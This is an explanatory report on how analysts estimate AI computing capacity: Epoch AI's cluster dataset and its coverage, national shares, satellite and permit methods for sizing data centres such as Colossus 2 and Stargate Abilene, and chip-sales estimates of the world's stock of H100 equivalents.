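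The coverage figures are rough because manufacturers and owners had not published most of the totals the researchers needed. The researchers relied instead on press reports and analysts' estimates. For example, they estimated Microsoft's H100s from its share of Nvidia's revenue, assuming that the share had stayed the same for a year. For TPUs, they assumed that Google made about 2 million in each of 2023 and 2024.

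Estimates of production include chips in clusters too small to meet the 1% threshold and chips not yet installed, both of which the dataset excludes by design. Its coverage of large, working clusters is therefore somewhat higher than the headline figure of 10–20%.

Coverage is even better for the clusters that trained the best-known models. The researchers searched the dataset for a cluster that could have run each of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found one for 12 of them, although three of these matches were unconfirmed. They found matches for GPT-4 and Grok 3, but not for GPT-4o or any of the three Claude models on the list.

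### Why owners keep clusters secret

Companies can attract investors and customers by announcing a large cluster, but announcing it also reveals their plans to competitors. Once they have announced their biggest cluster, they have less reason to mention the smaller ones. Hyperscalers own dozens of clusters, so public announcements leave out a large part of their capacity.

Chips that Nvidia and AMD sell are easier to find because both companies have many customers and like to advertise successful projects. Google, which until recently did not sell TPUs, had little reason to publicise more than a few of its TPU clusters. The same was true of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta with the chips they designed for themselves.

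Chinese owners also have reason to keep quiet because of the US government. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, American officials often responded to news of a Chinese supercomputer by adding its owner or suppliers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The US then introduced export controls on AI chips in October 2022. A company that has smuggled chips has an even stronger reason not to publicise its cluster.

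Chinese announcements are harder to use. Many omit the number and type of chips, or give a computing speed without the number format. Some give a single total for a computing zone with several campuses, and others give the number of server racks.

Epoch AI publishes its Chinese entries without names or links and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It does this to protect its sources, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Some Chinese web pages cited in public reports no longer contain the relevant information, and malware has replaced others. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request.

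This precaution is sensible, but it prevents most readers from checking the Chinese total. The public file places clusters in mainland China at the same point on the map. A rounded figure of 10,000 chips could mean anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000. An outsider who finds a Chinese cluster in the news therefore cannot reliably tell whether the dataset already includes it.

### How far the true shares could differ

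Suppose a dataset covers 15% of the world's AI compute and puts 75% of that in the United States. The American clusters in the dataset then make up 11% of the world total:

0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125

Without other evidence, the missing 85% could be anywhere. If none of it is in the United States, the American share of the world total is 11%. If all of it is, the share is 96%:

0.1125 + 0.85 = 0.9625

The same calculation puts China's share between 2% and 87%, so the dataset alone is not enough to prove that the United States is ahead. Better coverage would narrow these ranges only slowly. Even at 20% coverage, the American share could be from 15% to 95%.

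The confidence intervals for ownership don't capture this uncertainty. To calculate them, Epoch AI drew clusters at random from its dataset, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shares. It did this 1,000 times. This method measures how much the result depends on a few large clusters, but it doesn't account for clusters missing from the dataset, which may be quite different from those in it.

The extremes are very unlikely, because the dataset would have to include every cluster in one country and none in another. The conclusion would change if the United States had only half of the world's AI compute, but for that to be true, the dataset would have to cover American clusters three times as well as those elsewhere, for example by including 22.5% of American compute and 7.5% of the rest.

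### Checks against other estimates

The best evidence on this comes from a separate estimate by IDC, a market research firm, of the total 16-bit computing speed of the AI chips in China. The table compares this estimate with the speed of the clusters in the dataset, in units of 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| End of year | Dataset | IDC's total for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
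| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

Chinese owners became more secretive during these years, but coverage did not fall. The number of new Chinese entries dropped in 2021 and 2022 and recovered in 2024.

For the United States, the researchers compared their entries with estimates of the chips owned by major American companies and found coverage of about 15%. Coverage therefore seems similar in the two countries, which is the main reason to believe that the dataset's shares are roughly right. However, the American check includes chips that the companies keep abroad, while the Chinese check covers only chips located in China.

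Dividing each country's share of the dataset by its coverage gives a corrected share of the world total. The table shows how this corrected share changes under different assumptions.

| Coverage of US, China, elsewhere | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 15%, 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 15%, 20%, 15% | 78% | 12% |
| 10%, 20%, 15% | 84% | 8% |
| 20%, 10%, 15% | 63% | 25% |
| 15%, 20%, 5% | 65% | 10% |

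The second row uses the researchers' estimates for the two countries and assumes average coverage elsewhere. The next two rows set coverage at 10% for one country and 20% for the other, then the reverse. If those limits are right, the American share was between about 63% and 84% in early 2025, and the Chinese share between 8% and 25%. These ranges are far narrower than 11–96%, but still too wide to show whether a country gained or lost a few points in a year.

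The American clusters in the dataset had a combined speed of 910 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in March 2025, more than IDC's figure for the whole of China a few months earlier. The United States would therefore be ahead even if the dataset had found every American cluster. With coverage of 15%, the American total would be about eight times China's.

IDC's total could be too low. By public estimates, ByteDance and Tencent had about 540,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation between them by the end of 2024. If these were all H100s in China, they would account for about three-quarters of IDC's total, leaving little for everyone else. Many were probably the much slower H20s, and some may be abroad, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict with IDC's total. But if IDC has missed half of China's compute, the dataset covers only 10% of it, and the fourth row of the table is closer to the truth.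 China would be level with the United States only if IDC's total were too low by a factor of eight.

The researchers did not estimate coverage outside the United States and China, and neither check helps there. If coverage was only 5%, as in the last row of the table, those other countries had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, two and a half times their share of the dataset. Epoch AI warns that any country's share could easily be wrong by five percentage points or more, so the dataset can't show whether Norway (1.8%) had more AI compute than Japan (1.4%).

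The rise in company ownership is more certain, even though no outside total supports it. Governments and universities usually disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the missing clusters probably belong mostly to companies, and the true company share in 2025 was probably above 80%.

### The database since 2025

People who quote these figures often leave out their limits. In February 2026, *The AI Weekly* (MUFG, 2026), a bank's newsletter, stated that the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute", and cited Epoch AI. The original figure was for known clusters in the United States almost a year earlier. The database's own web page, *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), similarly stated that the country had about three-quarters of "global AI supercomputer performance", although a disclaimer at the top of the page gave the coverage as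 10–20%.

The US and Chinese shares stayed within five percentage points of the earlier figures as the database grew. *Compute Power by Geography*, a third-party analysis by Visuals for Humans of a later version with 786 clusters, puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%. China's share appears to have fallen, but the change is small enough that it may only reflect which clusters Epoch AI added.

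Coverage can shrink quickly because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year and the database added no chips, coverage of 15% would fall to about 6%. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database of AI data centres, which tracks individual sites using satellite images as well as announcements.

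## Satellite images, permits and the size of individual sites

Large AI data centres turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and most need cooling equipment outside the building. Analysts can see this equipment from above, even if the owner has announced nothing. They can use it to estimate how much power the computers draw, and then how many chips there are. Epoch AI's newer database relies on this method, along with permits and company statements.

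### Finding a site and recognising it

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centres with company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, its researchers scanned satellite images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their similarity to Amazon's buildings in Indiana. A search can also turn up other sites, as when the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

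From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row along the side. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

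*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A substation next to a data centre may also serve something else nearby, according to the guide.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which considers them poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. A private cluster that nobody has mentioned in public could therefore go unnoticed even though its cooling units are visible from above.

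### Dating the construction

Satellite images show more clearly when a known site was built than when the chips inside started work. Analysts can see the land being cleared, then foundations, steel frames, roofs and finally cooling units.

Epoch AI used an image, a company announcement and a state filing to date buildings at the site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle's chips serve OpenAI. Builders began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings in May 2024. In an image from 26 September 2025, cars were parked neatly beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Crusoe, which built the site, announced days later that the first phase was live. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* therefore dates Building 1 to September, 16 months after work began, and Building 2 to December, when its data halls were due to be finished, according to a state filing.

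Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete in satellite images by 24 March 2026. But on 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational at the site, only enough for two buildings, so Epoch AI moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The images alone might have led to a date two months too early. Epoch AI had no such statement for the last two buildings, so it assumed they would progress at the same pace as Building 3 and dated them to 1 November. A quarter of the capacity it lists for Abilene depends on that assumption.

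Images can also show that a company's announcement was premature. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and images from that week support this. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days before that statement, and that some of the steel was still missing in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The site's planned opening date also moved from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an initial phase.

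### What permits add

Permits can reveal plans for buildings that don't exist yet. Most large data centres in the United States need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Suppose a permit lists 60 generators of 2.5 megawatts. Together they could supply 150 megawatts, which is about the site's peak demand if the owner wants to keep all of it running during a power cut. With a peak PUE of 1.2, about 125 megawatts of that would go to the IT equipment.

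This calculation is becoming less dependable. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. But permit applications often contain other useful details, such as blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements with local governments can also help.

Comparing permits with images is most useful when the two disagree. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35, so an analyst relying on the permit alone would have badly underestimated the power available at the site. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

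Plans also change after a company files them. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, builders paused work on the second phase in January 2025. By May 2026 they were preparing land for a different design with nine buildings. Some local governments put no permits online, and rules vary even more outside the United States.

### From cooling units to IT power

Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

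IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because lights and power supplies also produce heat. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first part of the method. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document for the site lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

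144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both describe how much heat the towers can remove rather than how much power the computers use. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by an overhead factor of 1 to 1.2 would give 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts per building. Spare towers could explain part of the gap, because operators install extra cooling in case a unit fails. The permit is strong evidence that the model estimates the towers' cooling capacity well, but it doesn't confirm the building's IT power.

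The model's estimates can also be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the type of cooling. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the equipment for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which use fans but don't evaporate water. Lockwood notes on a personal website that over 90% of the facility uses this kind of dry cooling.

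Evaporating water carries away a lot of heat, so a cooling tower can remove far more than a dry unit that looks similar from above. Colossus 2 needed 121 air-cooled chillers to support about 200 megawatts, or 1.7 megawatts each, while one of Google's towers can support 30 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the earlier, mistaken figure, and no longer lists the cooling model among its evidence for the site.

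That mistake was easy to catch because the result was absurd. An error of 50% would not have looked suspicious, and Epoch AI might have published it.

### From IT power to chips

Once analysts have an estimate of IT power, they can divide it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server and network overhead)

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

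At Abilene, Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts of total facility power per building. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and about 2.1 kilowatts for each GB200-class chip, this gives:

147 megawatts ÷ 1.4 = 105 megawatts of IT power

105 megawatts ÷ 2.1 kilowatts = 50,000 chips

Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a building holds roughly 127,000 H100e and the whole site just over a million.

Crusoe reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, 2% less than the calculation gives. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts, which is also 103 megawatts each. This is good evidence that the figure is right, but it isn't fully independent, since Oracle leases the buildings Crusoe built and both companies may be quoting the same design document.

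Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of an Abilene building, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, which would mean about 48,000 to 65,000 chips. An analyst with only one of these estimates could have overestimated the number of chips by 30%, even though the site is one of the best documented in the world.

The calculation is less certain when nobody has disclosed the type of chip, because Epoch AI then infers it from data on the owner's recent chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and *Google Council Bluffs (East)* both list 237 megawatts of IT power, the same as Google's nearby Omaha site. But Papillion has only 101,000 H100e because its TPUs are older, while Omaha has 199,000 and Council Bluffs 339,000. A wrong guess about the generation of a chip could therefore change the result more than a serious error in the power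 estimate.

If the owner discloses the number of chips, analysts can work out the IT power from that instead, as Pilz's team did for Colossus. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than the cooling model but can rarely use it.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it lists a site at 100 megawatts, there is a four in five chance that the real figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

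Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but it has been more accurate in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. When compared with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. However, the researchers adjusted the model after seeing some of these comparisons, so it may do worse at new sites, and the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide.

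For sites that have held the record for size, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 1.3 in computing capacity and three months in the opening date. For other sites, which it has studied less, it allows for a factor of 1.5 and six months.

When analysts add up many sites, random errors should partly cancel out, but errors in a shared assumption, such as the standard peak PUE or the chips in a typical Google building, would not.

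Forecasts have tended to be too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. According to Epoch AI's later timelines, Colossus 2 passed that mark in about June and Abilene in about November, each about four months late. The paper also forecast that Colossus 2 would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which was close.

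Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they show little about the number and type of chips or the power in use. In a report, the Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show chips, but argues that they are valuable for verifying construction and roughly estimating capacity. It notes that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The report's author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report is not an outside review of it.

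So far, satellite images have been good evidence of how much power a site could use, at least when the cooling equipment is visible. Evidence about the chips has nearly always come from other sources.

### Colossus 2: checking the owner's figures

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". 3dtested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts that month.

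SpaceX's S-1 later provided figures that Epoch AI could compare with the images. It described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers, and adding 14% for the network and other computing equipment gives the 239 megawatts. SpaceX then described a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more with over 400 megawatts. Together these make 440,000 GPUs:

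(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts of IT power

The filing described the last stage as a future expansion, so Epoch AI needed other evidence that SpaceX had built it. By mid-June, the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. Both are within about 10% of the filing's figure.

Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the site would need about 1.5 gigawatts in total. In *Colossus 1 & 2*, Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, used images from May to estimate that the site had about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity, with more under construction. If Epoch AI's new estimate is right, SpaceX has probably added at least 200 megawatts of generation since May.

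### Horinger: a site with few permits

The size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, is harder to estimate. Epoch AI cites no permits for it, and Huawei has disclosed little about the chips there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and Ascend 910B and 910C chips that amount to about 81,000 H100 equivalents.

Huawei began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Two of them later received enough cooling for AI work, and Epoch AI leaves out the third. The researchers looked for signs of moving fans to decide when a building had opened. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves coloured marks in the image. They found these marks at Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above its towers but none above Building 4, where a crane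 was still at work. By May, Building 4 had moving fans and parked cars, and they counted it as operational.

Local announcements partly replace permits as evidence. In September 2026, the local government reported that another building at the site had passed a completion check. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing servers and expects the building to open in late December, which would bring the site's computing capacity to the equivalent of 104,000 H100 chips.

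The number of chips is less certain than the dates. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the server racks are in use, because that is the reported rate for the whole Horinger district. The rate in Huawei's buildings could be higher or lower. If every rack were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

Even that would be small next to the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and the newer estimate for Colossus 2 lowers this to about 5.5%. Horinger has almost 14% as much IT power, but Colossus 2's chips deliver about two and a half times as much peak speed per megawatt. These figures don't show how the two countries compare, because China may have larger sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, or more compute spread over smaller ones.

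### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power. The five largest are all in the United States.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
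| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The table's ranking is less certain than it looks. New Carlisle ranked first by IT power in early November, before Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are nearly tied, and a 30% error in either estimate would change their ranking.

Epoch AI also tracks how quickly the record for a single site has grown. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's Papillion, with 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 passed it a month later with 100,000. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus then each held the record before Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in the summer of 2026.

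Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten of these records and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The latest estimate for Colossus 2 is almost exactly on the trend. But the growth rate is uncertain because there are only ten points, each with its own error. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. That range includes the 2.5 times a year that Pilz's team found for the leading clusters of 2019 to 2025, so growth may not have accelerated.

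The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. At these rates, the largest site's peak speed per megawatt rises by about 40% a year.

Several sites under construction would be much larger than today's. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 2,263 megawatts for Fairwater in Wisconsin in 2028 and 1,925 for New Carlisle. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected other sites to catch up.

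Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and it has a significant chance of completion. Adding up all announced plans would greatly exaggerate future capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that half of proposed data centres over 100 megawatts will go ahead, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that companies will use about 25% of the planned power. This leaves out projects that go ahead at a smaller size, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

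### Why SemiAnalysis ranks sites differently

SemiAnalysis sells access to a model that tracks 5,000 facilities worldwide. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) lists the model's sources as property records, permits, power use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. Software helps analysts examine new images frequently. The model covers far more sites than Epoch AI's database, but only customers can see most of its results, so outsiders can't check them as they can check Epoch AI's.

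At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach one gigawatt. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. SemiAnalysis sometimes counts several campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast links allow a developer to train a model across them, while Epoch AI lists them separately. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) sites have a combined 711 megawatts of IT power. Counted as one entry, they would rank fourth in the table, ahead of Prometheus, although none of them is near the top alone.

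The two organisations may also count different computers. Data Center Richness reports that SemiAnalysis put the capacity of Google's Columbus sites at more than a gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts were for AI. A ranking by total capacity would count all of it, whereas Epoch AI tries to count only AI chips.

SemiAnalysis uses other definitions too. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single "coherent" cluster in operation, excluding Google because it trains across several data centres. By then Epoch AI already ranked New Carlisle higher, at 300,000 H100e, but it ranks sites and warns that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

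Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Colossus 1 has roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Counting each GB200 as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), the total is about 276,000 H100e, the same figure as in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

### What stays hidden

Some large buildings have no cooling equipment that analysts can measure. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover this design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but the existing buildings will remain difficult to assess.

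Smaller sites are a more serious gap. Epoch AI generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 megawatts of IT power, with a lower threshold abroad, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A cluster of 10,000 GB200-class chips needs only about 21 megawatts and may share an ordinary-looking building with other tenants. Many private clusters are probably like this.

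Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity doesn't show who uses it or how the chips are divided among them. Cars in the car park and moving fans show that a building is in use, but not how hard its chips are working. Thermal images may help show this. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that measures heat with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones, which can help show when a data centre has started operating.

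The database has nevertheless grown quickly. In November 2025 it started with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of compute. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 13 sites added since September had raised coverage by only two percentage points, probably because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

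If the database covers 46% of AI compute, the missing compute is slightly larger than everything in it. If the missing compute needs the same power per unit of computing, it would use about 18 gigawatts of IT power, the equivalent of about 370 sites of 50 megawatts each. The coverage estimate has a wide interval because Epoch AI compares the capacity it has found with a separate estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold.

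## Chip sales, company accounts and the total stock

Analysts can use chip sales to estimate how many AI chips exist, and roughly who bought them, without locating the clusters. Only a few companies design AI chips in large numbers, and most of them report their revenue to investors. Their sales include chips in clusters that have not been announced or seen in satellite images. Epoch AI publishes three linked sets of estimates of this kind, covering the chips that manufacturers have sold, the companies that own them and the AI developers that use them.

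### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia has sold most of the world's AI compute, so most of the work concerns its accounts. Epoch AI repeats the same calculation for each model of chip and each quarter, and then converts the result to H100e:

number of chips = revenue from the model ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports its data centre revenue every quarter and separates "compute" from networking. Compute brought in $11.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later. The researchers assume that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. They divide the revenue between chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, for example that the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

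For the third quarter of 2022, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists A100 sales of $2,582 million at an average price of $12,000:

$2,582 million ÷ $12,000 ≈ 215,200 chips

215,200 chips × 0.3153 H100e per chip ≈ 67,900 H100e

The 90% interval for that quarter runs from about 165,500 to 279,500 chips, or a factor of 1.3 either way.

Chip prices are uncertain because Nvidia rarely discloses them. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000. The researchers use $27,000–35,000 for 2023, $22,000–30,000 for 2025, and $33,000–42,000 for each GPU in a GB200 system. When Nvidia sells a complete server, its revenue also includes processors and other parts, so dividing that revenue by the price of a GPU alone would overestimate the number of chips. Other companies assemble most servers, and the researchers widen their price ranges to account for the ones Nvidia sells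 complete.

Monte Carlo simulation accounts for the uncertainty in the inputs. A program picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results form the interval.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a check in late 2025 when he disclosed how many GPUs the company had shipped outside China.

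| Shipped by October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's count |
|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million |

Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so the figure corresponds to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate for the H100 and H200 closely matches Nvidia's disclosed number. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), however, a bug fix in January 2026 pushed the estimate above that number, and the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly to compensate, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The Blackwell estimate is still 15% too low. If the missing 460,000 GPUs were all of the GB200 class, they would add about 1.15 million H100e.

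### Custom and Chinese chips

Google's TPUs had no market price before 2026, because Google kept all of them. Researchers can instead estimate Google's spending from the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and sells them to Google. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said custom processors made up 65–70% of this revenue, or $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent roughly $12 billion in 2025.

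The researchers then estimate the price of a TPU by adding up the costs of its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin of about 60%. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make:

$5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $12,500

Their median is $12,000, while other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

Estimates of Google's computing capacity also depend heavily on which TPU generation it was buying at a given time. In January 2026 the researchers learned from experts that TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next. Updating their model, mainly to reflect this, raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

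The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 had a larger error. The researchers used satellite images and company statements about two Amazon sites, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held, which gave a total of about 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. The correction lowered the estimate by roughly 700,000 H100e.

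Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ even more. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the others. It converts these to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval excludes the Commerce Department's figure, so it reflects confidence in SemiAnalysis more than the range of published estimates.

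Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, discloses its unit sales in its annual report, which lists 117,436 units for 2025. Judging by revenue, about 7,200 were probably small chips for devices. The other 110,000 count as about 0.26 H100e each, or 29,000 in total. This evidence is unusually good, but it covers only a tiny part of the world's stock.

### The world total

All designers together had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. Nvidia's chips made up over 13 million. The first release put the total at more than 15 million, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. Its Nvidia data ended in October 2025, so another quarter of sales probably explains most of the increase to 20 million. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by designer, implies that the five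 largest designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025.

According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals in the sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If the world total were equally uncertain, the range for the end of 2025 would be about 13 to 30 million. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different chip designers partly cancel out and Nvidia's own counts limit the error in the largest part of the total.

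The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate from the 4.5 million H100e added in the last quarter of 2025, 2026 would add about 33 million, for a total of around 53 million. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same growth from the total of 20 million at the end of 2025 would give 52 million. The two results are not independent, because both growth rates come from the same sales data. With an error of 1.5 times either way, the total at the end of 2026 would be between 35 and 80 million H100e.

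TPU sales recently grew faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100e. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that the company's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest quarter, more than in all of its 2024 financial year.

The total leaves out several smaller chip families, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The total also leaves out gaming cards, which some people use for small AI projects.

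### Retired chips and chips not yet installed

Epoch AI doesn't subtract scrapped chips from its total. This makes little difference while sales are growing fast, because old chips are few and slow by current standards. If every A100 from the third quarter of 2022 had been scrapped, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by 0.3%. Scrapping would matter more if sales stopped growing.

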